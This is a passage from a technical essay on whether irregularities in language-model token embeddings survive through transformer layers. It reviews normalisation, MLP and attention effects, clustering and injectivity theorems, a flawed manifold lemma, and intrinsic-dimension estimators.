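where s is the root mean square of the coordinates of x. The bracket removes the part of a difference that points along x, which is the difference in length. The factor 1/s magnifies what remains if x is short and shrinks it if x is long. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the average coordinate and then does the same.

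In two dimensions, for example, the vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are 0.14 apart, and so are (10, 0) and (10, 0.14). After RMSNorm, the first pair is 2 apart and the second pair is 0.02 apart. Short neighbouring vectors can therefore receive very different updates, which would break up a dense cluster near the origin like the one Quemy found in GPT-2's embedding matrix. GPT-2 weakens this effect by adding a position vector before normalisation, which moves the whole cluster away from the origin.

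The stream itself keeps its lengths, so differences in length turn into differences in direction. If the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0) both receive the update (0, 1), they become (1, 1) and (2, 1), which point 45 and 27 degrees above the horizontal, so the next block receives two different inputs. Only the final normalisation, which acts on the stream itself just before the output, removes length permanently.

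As updates accumulate, the vectors in the stream tend to grow, so s rises and each block responds less to a given difference. Fernando and Guitchounts' figures fit this account. In Llama, the ratio of the overall size of a layer's own contribution, J, to that of I + J falls from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones. Late layers should therefore disturb a typical direction less, although their largest and smallest singular values still differ by a factor of 100,000 or more.

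### The MLP

In its simplest form, the MLP acts on the vector x at each position as follows:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The function σ makes each hidden unit's response nonlinear. The folding example above is an MLP with one hidden unit whose σ has a sharp bend at zero. Halving its output weight makes the map send the whole positive half-line to a single point instead of folding it. GPT-2, Pythia, Mistral and Llemma use smooth versions of σ, which round off the creases. Smooth maps can still create singularities where I + J sends a direction to zero, just as the smooth map from t to (t², t³) turns a straight line into a cusp.

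In the model that Jaca and colleagues studied, the MLP block increases the average squared length of a small random difference in its input at every layer except the first few. They found qualitatively the same results in Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has a different design.

In *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026) prove that, in an idealised model with all vectors on a sphere, an MLP with one specially designed hidden unit can bring almost any starting arrangement of tokens arbitrarily close to a chosen point, whatever the attention weights are. By the same reasoning, an MLP can drive tokens apart. The paper also compares the MLP's strongest push with an upper bound on attention's push in Pythia-410M, TinyLlama-1.1B and a small GPT-2-style model. The two were often of similar size, and in some layers the MLP's was larger. But the search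 for the MLP's strongest push covered the whole sphere, and real token vectors may seldom lie where it occurs.

### Attention

At the last position, an attention head averages transformed vectors from the prefix and from the last token itself:

y = Σ a_j V x_j

The weights a_j add up to 1 and depend on how well each position matches the last token. If the last token's vector changes by δ, the output changes by

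δy = a_last V δ + Σ (δa_j) V x_j

The term a_last V δ passes on the difference itself, scaled by the weight that the token gives to its own position, so a weight of 0.05 passes on a twentieth of Vδ. The sum describes the effect of the change in attention weights. Suppose one candidate for the last token gives two prefix positions weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and its neighbour gives them 0.5 each. If the transformed vectors at those positions are 10 units apart, the change in weights alone separates the two outputs by 4 units. If both candidates use the same weights, attention to the prefix shifts them equally and doesn't change the distance between them.

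Attention averages over positions within a text. After a fixed prefix, a token and its neighbours in the vocabulary are alternatives for the same position, so attention does not average them together. Its averaging therefore gives no direct reason to expect the area around "Xan" to become smoother.

Attention gives a token a different vector after each prefix, so each token becomes a cloud of vectors when many prefixes are sampled. Suppose these clouds have a width of 0.1 and their centres lie along two crossing lines. The neighbour count reflects the scatter between contexts at radii below 0.1, but the crossing is still visible at larger radii. If the scatter is wider than the irregular region, a sample from running text will hide the irregularity, even if it survives for each prefix taken separately.

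### The theory that attention draws tokens together

The strongest theoretical case for smoothing comes from Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, who treat the tokens of a text as particles that attract one another through attention. Layers become continuous time, and normalisation keeps the particles on a sphere. Each one moves according to

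dx_i/dt = P( Σ a_ij x_j )

where the weight a_ij grows exponentially with the similarity of tokens i and j, and P removes any motion off the sphere. Every token thus moves towards a weighted average of the tokens in the text, with the most similar ones counting most.

The main theorem, stated in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025), is that in three or more dimensions almost every starting arrangement of tokens converges to a single point as time goes to infinity. When attention is sharply focused, the tokens first gather into several tight clusters, and the time before these merge grows exponentially with the sharpness of attention. A deep model might therefore reach its last layer while its tokens are still in many clusters. The theorem applies to a model without MLPs or causal masking (which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions), and with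 identity matrices in place of learned attention weights.

*Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for stacked layers. In a network of attention alone, the matrix of token vectors approaches rank 1 doubly exponentially with depth. For example, if each layer squares the remaining difference, 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001, then 0.00000001. Residual connections counteract this collapse. However, *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) surveys later results showing that residual connections can fail to prevent collapse unless the weights are large, and that some choices of attention weights still lead to collapse with LayerNorm.

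The position of the normalisation also affects how fast the tokens align. In a symmetric version of the particle model, Rigollet finds that the gap between the tokens' cosine similarity and 1 shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t) if normalisation acts on the stream itself, and in proportion to 1/t² if it acts only on the copy that enters attention, as in GPT-2 and Llama. At t = 10 these factors are about two billionths and one hundredth. The second rate is slower because the vectors grow longer, so each update turns them less (*Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, 2025).

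Even if a trained model behaved like this, irregular tokens would not necessarily become smooth. The theorem is about tokens at different positions in one text, whereas the neighbourhood of "Xan" consists of alternative tokens at one position. Clustering could still affect these alternatives indirectly. If the prefix has settled into a few clusters and the last token moves towards the nearest one, candidates for the last token that start near the same cluster would end up close together, and candidates on the border between two clusters would separate.

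Two points that follow the same smooth equation of motion never meet in finite time, so at any finite depth the idealised model squeezes and stretches the space of candidates without removing a crossing or a cusp. If the squeeze is equal in all directions, the slopes of the neighbour counts do not change either. Rounding sets a practical limit. Jaca and colleagues found that the smallest differences disappeared into a floor of about 0.0005, caused by 16-bit arithmetic. Irregularities smaller than this are lost in the computation, even if the idealised model preserves them.

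### Collapse and diversity in trained models

Some of the predicted clustering does occur. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports a group of tokens in GPT-2 Medium whose pairwise cosine similarity is 1. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) finds clusters of directions in the deeper layers of a trained 24-layer model with MLPs and LayerNorm, and similar behaviour in GPT-2. *ShiftRAG* (2026) reports that token states in Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B become more aligned and occupy fewer effective directions with depth, most clearly in the late layers.

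The extent of the collapse varies greatly between models. The LessWrong post *Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* measures the share of token pairs in a text with a cosine similarity above 0.9. On ordinary prompts, this share reaches 0.87 to 0.97 in GPT-2 Small but stays between about 0.01 and 0.16 in GPT-2 Large and XL. In GPT-2 Large with random weights, the share levels off at around 0.75, so training reduces the collapse in that model.

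High cosine similarity is weak evidence that neighbourhoods have shrunk. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995 without changing the distance between them. Trained models make large shared shifts of this kind. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, followed average hidden states through Pythia-160M and found that a shift common to all of them accounts for a median of 76 per cent of the squared movement per layer.

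Effective rank depends on the whole spread of the vectors and suggests more diversity. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, measured it for texts of 2,000 tokens from seven datasets. The table shows the results for their six transformers. Rank is given as a fraction of its maximum, and the last column gives the result after they replaced selected attention and MLP weights with random Gaussian values.

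| Model | Share of peak rank left at output | Output rank, trained | Output rank, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 96.5% | 0.321 | 0.214 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 90.1% | 0.349 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 93.3% | 0.444 | 0.213 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 91.4% | 0.486 | 0.231 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89.5% | 0.527 | 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.2% | 0.372 | 0.554 |

In Llama, an output rank of 0.527 corresponds to about 1,050 effective directions among 2,000 tokens, so the tokens are far from collapsing to a single point. With random weights, the figure is about 24. The late decline reported in *ShiftRAG* is compatible with this, since Llama loses about a tenth of its peak diversity by the output. Qwen is the exception because it loses more than a third, and its trained weights preserve less diversity than the Gaussian ones. Two other ways of drawing random weights gave Qwen ranks below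 0.1, so whether its trained or random weights preserve more diversity depends on how the random weights are drawn.

Collapse seems to be strongest at the start of training. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that average similarity between states in the last layers of four Pythia models, including the 1.4B and 2.8B versions, jumps from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. The finished Pythia models in the table have high diversity, although the two studies use different measures. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) reports that in an untrained network with normalisation on the stream itself, attention raises similarity at every layer and the MLP reduces it slightly. The MLP has a larger role after training in the theory that Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi present in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation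 of Transformers* (2026). In their model, tokens cluster in the early layers, and a trained MLP lets them leave the clustered state near the final layer.

All these figures describe tokens at different positions in a text. Jaca and colleagues came closer to measuring a single neighbourhood by placing a small cluster of artificial vectors around one token and following it through the layers. The distances grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank again near the end. In the middle layers they were almost exactly proportional to their starting size (the fitted exponent was 0.993), so at that scale the network acts as a linear map, which can stretch and squeeze but cannot fold. Real tokens are further apart than these artificial vectors, so folds between them remain possible. Direct comparisons of token pairs are rarer. *TIDE* (2026) swapped single tokens in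 template sentences and reports that some pairs with poorly trained embeddings have nearly indistinguishable hidden states across the layers of a 1B Llama model.

Quemy's study measures most directly whether crowded and isolated tokens stay that way. For each of 25,268 tokens in Pythia-160M, Quemy averaged the hidden states at all positions where that token comes next, then measured local density by the distance to the tenth-nearest average. A token's density relative to the others was largely stable through all thirteen recorded states. On a scale where 1 means perfect stability, the scores were 0.79 to 0.87 across two text collections and a larger Pythia model. Tokens also did not tend to drift towards denser regions. Their movement had a component towards higher density in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent after Quemy shuffled which direction was paired with which token.

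This is evidence against a general pull of the vocabulary into dense clusters, but it is weaker evidence about irregular tokens. The trajectory for "dog" starts from the average embedding of the words that precede it, such as "the" and "her", and never passes through the embedding of "dog" itself. Density also does not determine dimension, since a token's surroundings can change from a sheet to a line while staying equally crowded. Some of the stability may come from the averaging. For a token with five occurrences, sampling noise at the final layer is 40 per cent of the typical distance between tokens, so noise alone could make rare tokens look isolated at every layer.

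## What the theorems prove about persistence

Quemy's measurements depend on how often each token occurs in a sample of text. The theorems don't, but each has conditions that a trained model may not meet. Robinson and colleagues prove that most smooth functions would carry the whole token subspace, including its singularities, into a model's responses, but their result idealises the model. Nikolaou and colleagues describe the model more realistically and prove that almost every standard transformer gives different prompts different hidden states. Their result covers only separate points, not a continuous shape like the token subspace.

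### The embedding theorem

A closed curve scribbled on paper usually crosses itself, and nudging it slightly only moves the crossings. In three dimensions, a slight nudge separates the strands. Counting equations and unknowns explains the difference. Choosing two points on a smooth shape of dimension d takes 2d numbers, and the two points land on the same spot in an N-dimensional space only if N equations hold. If N is greater than 2d, there are more equations than unknowns, and typically no pair of points satisfies them all.

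In *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, Robinson and colleagues apply this count to a model's responses. A function f takes a window of n vectors, each with D coordinates, and returns the next vector. The window then drops its oldest vector and adds the new one. A second function g records k numbers about each new vector, such as the probabilities of k tokens. The first n − 1 vectors stay fixed, and the last one ranges over Z, a compact smooth manifold of dimension d that contains the token subspace T. Recording m response positions turns each point of Z into a list of mk numbers. The theorem requires

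2d < m · min(k, D) ≤ n · min(k, D)

Under this condition, for a generic g and then a generic f, the map from Z to the recorded numbers is a smooth embedding. It never merges two points or flattens a direction, so the image is a copy of Z up to smooth bending and stretching. T lies inside Z, so its image has the same singularities as T. "Generic" means the function belongs to a residual set, an intersection of countably many open dense sets of functions.

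The minimum appears because thousands of probabilities computed from a 4,096-dimensional vector contain at most 4,096 independent numbers. For Llemma-7B, Robinson and colleagues took d to be 28, so 57 numbers are enough. In one version of their experiment, they recorded three probabilities at each of 30 positions, for a total of 90.

The published proof has a gap where it uses the inequality to conclude that m must be at least 3. One response position with all 32,016 probabilities also satisfies the inequality, since 56 is less than 4,096. The gap looks repairable because the count of equations and unknowns works equally well for one position.

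A larger mismatch with real models arises after the first response position. In the theorem, the vector that f returns goes straight back into the window. A real model draws a token from its vocabulary and puts that token's embedding into the window. If it always picks the most probable token, a tiny change in the input can change which token it picks and make the next response jump. Averaging over many random draws removes the jumps, but the averages don't have the form the theorem assumes.

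Using only the first position avoids this difficulty, and there is some evidence that later positions add little. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) compares vectors of next-token log-probabilities from single steps with longer vectors that join several steps. The correlation dimension, which measures how fast the number of close pairs grows with distance, was nearly the same for both once the researchers allowed for added noise. But the points came from successive steps of a text, not from alternative tokens at one position.

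### From one token to a full window

In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson and colleagues let every token in a context window of length w vary. The space of possible windows, T^w, then lies in a manifold of dimension wd. If each response position supplies D independent numbers, the condition becomes

m > 2wd / D, with m ≤ w

The longest response allowed has m = w tokens, where w is the window length. At that length, w cancels and the condition becomes 2d < D, so a suitable number of response tokens exists exactly when d is less than half the vector width D.

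For GPT-2, the median local dimension at small radii is 389, and twice that is 778, just above the width of 768. GPT-2 would need 1,038 response tokens, but its window holds 1,024. For Mistral-7B, 2 × 48 = 96 is far below the width of 4,096, and 97 response tokens are enough. The table gives the figures that Robinson and colleagues used for all four models.

| Model | Width D | Window w | d, smaller radii | Response tokens needed | d, larger radii | Response tokens needed |
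|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 1,024 | 389 | 1,038 (too many) | 14 | 38 |
| Llemma-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,193 (too many) | 11 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 48 | 97 | 6 | 13 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 108 | 217 | 5 | 11 |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that singularities in Mistral and Pythia probably reach the output, and that those in GPT-2 and Llemma may too if the true dimension is lower than the small-radius estimate. GPT-2's failure is not very informative, because without the short vectors near the origin, the median dimension in Quemy's sample is 41, and 2 × 41 = 82 passes easily. Llemma's 4,096 is probably a cap rather than a real dimension.

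The choice of d is the weakest part of the calculation. Z has to contain every token, but the table sets d to the median local dimension, which half the tokens equal or exceed. Even the largest local dimension may be too small, because local dimension can underestimate d at singularities. For example, the three coordinate axes in ordinary space are each one-dimensional, but a smooth manifold containing all three needs three dimensions, because the axes point in three independent directions at the origin. Mistral and Pythia have a wide margin for error, since they satisfy the condition for any d up to 2,047, while the limit for GPT-2 is 383.

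All four models pass at larger radii, but those estimates leave out variation at small distances. A 14-dimensional surface might run close to most of GPT-2's tokens without containing the shape that the small-radius estimate describes. The large-radius estimates therefore support persistence only for a coarser shape, which lacks any singularity visible only at small radii.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still keep its singularities. When the condition fails, a generic map may create new crossings, as with the curve on paper. The condition assumes that the experimenter records at least D independent numbers per response token. If the experimenter recorded only the three highest probabilities, even a response as long as the window would be too short unless d were 1.

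Neither theorem is stated for hidden states at individual layers, but the same dimension count applies to them. After a fixed prefix, the one-step map at a given layer takes Z into a D-dimensional space. By Whitney's embedding theorem, a generic smooth map of this kind is an embedding if 2d < D. If Mistral's layers behaved like generic maps and d were 48, the singularities in its token embeddings would persist at every layer.

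This does not extend to long stretches of freely varying text. A continuous map cannot be one-to-one if it lowers the dimension. With 48 dimensions per token, 86 free tokens have 4,128 dimensions in total, more than the 4,096 coordinates of Mistral's last hidden state. A single hidden state therefore cannot hold a faithful copy of the space of 86-token contexts, so Robinson and colleagues need many response tokens to recover it.

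### Does a longer context remove singularities?

Robinson and colleagues also argue that adding context cannot permanently remove singularities. They use a lemma that if X and X × Y are both manifolds, then Y must be one too. So if T is not a manifold, T^(w−1) and T^w cannot both be manifolds, which means that at most every other window length could give a manifold.

The lemma is false for topological manifolds. In *The Cartesian Product of a Certain Nonmanifold and a Line Is E4*, Bing (1958) announced a counterexample now known as the dogbone space. He built it from three-dimensional space by shrinking each arc in a carefully tangled family to a point. The result is not a manifold, but its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space.

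The consequence about window lengths fails as well. Boals (1967), in *Non-Manifold Factors of Euclidean Spaces*, defined a class of spaces whose products with a line are Euclidean, and proved that the product of any two of them is Euclidean too. If B is a non-manifold in this class, then B × B is Euclidean. B³ is therefore a Euclidean space times B, which is Euclidean because B times a line is. The same argument applies to every higher power. If the token subspace were like B, a single token would have a singular neighbourhood, but the space of windows of any fixed length of two or more tokens would be a manifold. Compactness does not rule this out either, since *Rigid finite dimensional compacta whose squares are manifolds* constructs compact examples.

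The error is in the proof's claim that the projection of X × Y onto Y, which is used to recover Y, is a submersion. A submersion is a smooth map whose derivative reaches every direction in the target, so the term makes sense only if Y is already a smooth manifold.

A stronger statement holds for spaces that sit smoothly in Euclidean space. If T^w is a smooth submanifold of the space of windows for some window length w, then T is smooth. The proof uses the operation that writes one fixed token's embedding into every position except the first. This operation is smooth, sends T^w into itself, and has no further effect if repeated. By a standard theorem, the image of a smooth manifold under such an operation is smooth, and here the image is a copy of T. A single crossing or cusp in T therefore makes T^w non-smooth at every window length, not just at every other one.

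Crossings also persist in the purely topological sense. If a product is a manifold, its factors need not be manifolds, but their homology around each point (roughly, the pieces and holes left once the point is removed) must match that of Euclidean space. Bing's space meets this condition, but two crossing lines and a thread glued to a sheet do not. The counterexamples therefore undermine the general lemma but not its use for the simple singularities that researchers have suggested for tokens.

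However, T^w consists of tokens embedded one by one, before attention has combined them. The corrected lemma shows that lengthening the context does not smooth the input, but it implies nothing about what attention and MLP blocks do to that input.

### Why different prompts almost never collide

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with probability one over the random initial weights, any two different prompts within the context window have different last-token states. Their theorem covers causal transformers with at least one attention head per block and real-analytic components, meaning functions that equal a convergent power series near every point. It assumes that the initial weights are drawn from a distribution with a density and that training takes finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

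The proof uses the squared distance h(θ) between the last-token states of two fixed prompts when the model's weights are θ. Because h is real-analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. For example, θ² − 1 is zero at just two points. A function with a kink, such as max(θ, 0), can be zero on half the line without being zero everywhere, so the proof excludes activations of this type.

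The remaining step is to find one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If their last tokens differ, switching off the blocks makes the last state equal to the token's embedding plus its position vector. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, one attention head can focus almost entirely on the first mismatch and copy information about it to the last position. Either way, h is not zero everywhere, so this pair collides with probability zero under random initial weights. Because there are finitely many pairs, the weights that make at least one pair collide still form a set of measure zero.

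Each training step changes the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. Outside a set of measure zero, this map is locally invertible, so it cannot map a region of positive volume into the measure-zero set where collisions happen.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to each layer separately. At a given layer, either some pair of prompts collides for all weights, or all prompts are distinct for an open and dense set of weights whose complement has measure zero. von Strauss also notes that gradient clipping, hard limits on the weights and low-precision updates fall outside the proof. For output probabilities, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, give a similar result: two prompts produce the same output distribution with probability zero.

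Exceptions are easy to build by hand. If two tokens have identical embeddings, swapping one for the other never changes a hidden state. The theorem also sets no minimum distance, so two states a billionth of a unit apart count as distinct.

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances between the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no pair closer than their collision threshold of 0.000001. The table shows the smallest distance at three depths.

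| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

In the layer-by-layer plot for GPT-2 Small, the minimum also generally grows with depth. Von Strauss found the same tendency in Llama-3 and Qwen models using a less fragile measure, the 1st percentile of the distances between prompts and their nearest neighbours. Dividing this distance by the average length of the hidden states left it roughly stable across layers. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from the hidden states getting longer, so it is not evidence that layers move close prompts apart relative to the rest.

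In a second test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest last-token states and added every token in the vocabulary to each. They report more than 343 billion comparisons per model and no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma-3 1B. For Gemma, the total matches ten prefixes with about 34 billion token pairs each, so they probably compared tokens that followed the same prefix. GPT-2's smaller vocabulary would give only about 13 billion pairs in all. The test computes the one-step map for an entire vocabulary, which gives the cloud of points needed to follow irregular tokens. But they report only distances, not which tokens are near which, so readers cannot tell whether any token kept its neighbours.

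Von Strauss proves that a set of points stays distinct if each point moves by less than half the smallest distance between them. Rounding the stored hidden states to 8 bits caused no collisions in von Strauss's sample, but rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the weights to 4 bits. The two results are compatible because a model with rounded weights can still compute hidden states that differ by small amounts, while rounding the states themselves can erase those differences.

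### What separation leaves open

A map can keep all tokens distinct and still rearrange their neighbourhoods almost arbitrarily. Suppose 81 tokens lie on two perpendicular line segments that share a midpoint, with neighbours on each segment 0.05 units apart. A map could place all 81 in a single row, one unit apart. No tokens would merge, and the smallest distance between them would grow twentyfold, but the crossing would be gone.

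A continuous map can also fold the space between tokens without sending any two tokens to the same point. For example, squaring moves four tokens on a line from −2, −1, 0.5 and 1.5 to 4, 1, 0.25 and 2.25, which are all different. But squaring folds the line at zero, so the tokens that started at −1 and 1.5 are now next to each other, although the token at 0.5 was originally between them. One can still identify every token by its new position, but one cannot recover the original shape from the new positions alone.

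The proof of Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't extend to the continuous shape behind the tokens, because that shape contains uncountably many pairs of points. Even if each pair collides only for a set of weights with measure zero, uncountably many such sets can together cover all possible weights. Similarly, each single number between 0 and 1 has measure zero, but together these numbers make up the whole interval. Von Strauss also stresses that the result depends on having finitely many prompts.

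If the one-step map were known to be one-to-one on the whole compact shape, topological persistence would follow, because any continuous one-to-one map from a compact set into Euclidean space is a homeomorphism onto its image. Collision tests check injectivity only at the tokens, not in the space between them.

### Crossings, cusps and distances

Discarding a coordinate straightens the cusp y² = x³ but also flattens the plane around it. A cusp can disappear without any such flattening. Take the same curve in the form (t², t³). The map

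(x, y) → (x − |y|^(2/3), y)

sends it to a straight vertical line. It is a homeomorphism of the whole plane, since adding |y|^(2/3) back undoes it. But |y|^(2/3) becomes infinitely steep at y = 0, so the map is not smooth there. A diffeomorphism, which is smooth in both directions, cannot straighten the cusp. The curve reverses direction at its tip, and an invertible derivative sends opposite directions to opposite directions.

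The table compares three possible guarantees about a map from the embedding space to a later layer.

| What the map guarantees | Crossing | Cusp | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one on the tokens | may disappear | may disappear | may change |
| Homeomorphism on the inferred shape | survives | may disappear | may change |
| Diffeomorphism from the containing manifold Z to its image | survives | survives | may change |

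Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem gives the guarantee in the top row. Robinson and colleagues describe their result for tokens as a homeomorphism, but their embedding theorem gives the guarantee in the bottom row, because the map is smooth on Z and never flattens a direction. When the embedding theorem's conditions hold, suspected cusps such as "ember" in Mistral would therefore persist, as would crossings.

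None of these guarantees covers what a neighbour-counting test measures. For example, the map from t to t³ is a homeomorphism, so it keeps a line one-dimensional. But if the points start evenly spread along the line, those within r of zero after the map are those that started within r^(1/3). The count therefore grows as r^(1/3), and the measured dimension at zero drops from 1 to 1/3. A diffeomorphism cannot change the measured dimension this way at arbitrarily small radii, where it is close to an invertible linear map. At the radii a finite vocabulary allows, it can still hide a singularity from the test by squeezing the space.

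### How much "generic" covers

The embedding theorem covers most functions in the infinite-dimensional space of smooth functions. A transformer of a given design has finitely many weights, so the functions it can compute form a very small subset of that space. A property that holds for most smooth functions can fail for every function in such a small subset. For example, almost every smooth map from the interval [−1, 1] into three-dimensional space is an embedding, but a map that depends on its input t only through t² never is, because it sends t and −t to the same point.

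Transformers also have built-in restrictions. In models that end with RMSNorm, the final normalisation places every output vector on a sphere, which the learned scaling may stretch into an ellipsoid. A typical smooth map into D-dimensional space does not do this, so these models are not typical members of the class that the theorem describes. The restriction need not destroy any singularity, since a sphere of dimension D − 1 still has ample room for a 48-dimensional shape when D is 4,096.

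Training adds a further difficulty because it selects weights that improve prediction. If treating two groups of tokens alike helps, training might favour weights that bring the groups together, even if such weights are rare. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out exact collisions during training, but no corresponding theorem rules out folds in the inferred shape.

A topologically generic set can have probability zero. For example, we can list the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order and cover the first with an open interval of length 1/2, the second with one of length 1/4, the third with one of length 1/8, and so on. Together the intervals form an open and dense set, since every stretch of the line between 0 and 1 contains fractions. Repeating the construction with all the lengths divided by 2, then by 3, and so on gives more such sets, and the numbers that lie in all of them form a residual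 set. Its total length is zero, because the set made with lengths divided by n has length at most 1/n. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 will therefore almost surely fall outside this generic set.

Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this problem by working with probabilities over the weights of actual transformers. A comparable result for the embedding theorem would have to show that changing the weights can move the images of any two points on Z independently enough to prevent collisions, and can do the same for directions at each point. Robinson and colleagues do not show this, since they let f vary over all smooth functions.

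For a particular trained model, one can test part of the question without assuming genericity. An embedding must not flatten any direction, which one can check by computing Jacobians. In the early Llama layers that Fernando and Guitchounts measured, the smallest singular values were tiny but not zero, so those layers flattened no direction at the tested points. It is harder to rule out that the map sends two distant points to the same output. Smooth embeddings of a compact manifold are stable, so if a trained model's one-step map embeds Z, sufficiently small changes to the weights will not break the embedding.

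## How intrinsic dimension changes from layer to layer

Only measurements can show what a particular trained model does to its token subspace. Researchers have measured intrinsic dimension at every layer of dozens of models. Intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe a cloud of points locally. Most studies report it as a profile, with one number per layer.

### Dimension from ratios of distances

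TwoNN (two nearest neighbours), which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017), uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional region. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball whose radius is μ times smaller takes up a share μ^(−d) of that volume, so

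probability that r₂/r₁ is greater than μ = μ^(−d)

The density of the points cancels out, and only the dimension matters. In two dimensions, half the ratios exceed 1.41. In 20 dimensions, half exceed only 1.035, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. With N points, the most likely value of d is

d = N / Σ log(r₂/r₁)

For example, suppose five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.12, 1.20, 1.40 and 1.90. Their natural logarithms add up to 1.32, so d = 5/1.32 = 3.8. As a quick check, the median ratio alone gives log 2 / log 1.20, which is also 3.8.

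GRIDE (generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator) extends the method to more distant neighbours. Denti, Doimo and colleagues derived it in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021). In its usual form, μ is the distance to the 2k-th neighbour divided by the distance to the k-th. For evenly spread points, this ratio has the probability density

f(μ) = d · (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k, k) · μ^(d(2k−1)+1))

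where B(k, k) is a constant that depends only on k. No formula gives the most likely d directly, so a computer searches for it. Setting k to 1 gives TwoNN.

The median ratio is 2^(1/d) for every k. If the 32nd neighbour typically lies at distance 10.0 and the 64th at 10.5, then d is about log 2 / log 1.05 = 14.2. This is also the slope between those two neighbours on the log-log plot that Robinson and colleagues use. GRIDE therefore measures the same growth rate as their test, but combines all the points into one estimate.

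Both methods allow the density to vary across the cloud but assume that it is constant around each point, out to the second neighbour for TwoNN and the 2k-th for GRIDE. A wider neighbourhood makes this assumption more demanding, as *intRinsic* (2021) points out, although *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes GRIDE as relaxing it. The wider neighbourhood also makes GRIDE less sensitive to noise.

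The estimated dimension also depends on how far away the neighbours are. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a flat sheet and added a little noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2, but larger samples gave higher estimates because the nearest neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter. Researchers therefore look for a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate hardly changes.

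Embedding matrices may have no such plateau. When Quemy applied TwoNN to Pythia-160M's embedding matrix, the median estimate was 161 for random samples of 1,000 tokens, 78 for 4,000 and 28 for 16,000, and the estimate for the full vocabulary was 14. The measured change in dimension between the embeddings and a later layer can therefore depend heavily on how many points the researcher samples.

### A peak in the middle layers

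The most detailed study of these profiles is Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. It covers Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B, which all have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates. From each of three text collections (Bookcorpus, the Pile and WikiText-103), the researchers took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens and divided them into five groups of 10,000. They represented each sequence by its last token's hidden state and applied GRIDE at each layer, usually with k around 32.

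The estimated dimensions were in the tens, far below 4,096. In four of the models, a phase of high dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Doubling or halving k hardly changed the profiles, and 128-token sequences gave very similar results for Pythia and OPT.

Dimension stayed low at every layer when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each collection. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia the peak developed during training. The comparison with shuffled text is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers chose k separately for each case. For OLMo on Bookcorpus, for example, they used k = 32 for ordinary text and k = 8 for shuffled text.

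The shuffled sequences end in the same tokens, with the same frequencies, as the ordinary ones, so the two samples start from similar sets of last-token embeddings. The difference in the middle layers must therefore come mainly from the text before the last token. This means the peak largely reflects how the model processes coherent context, and is not simply the dimension of the token subspace carried forward.

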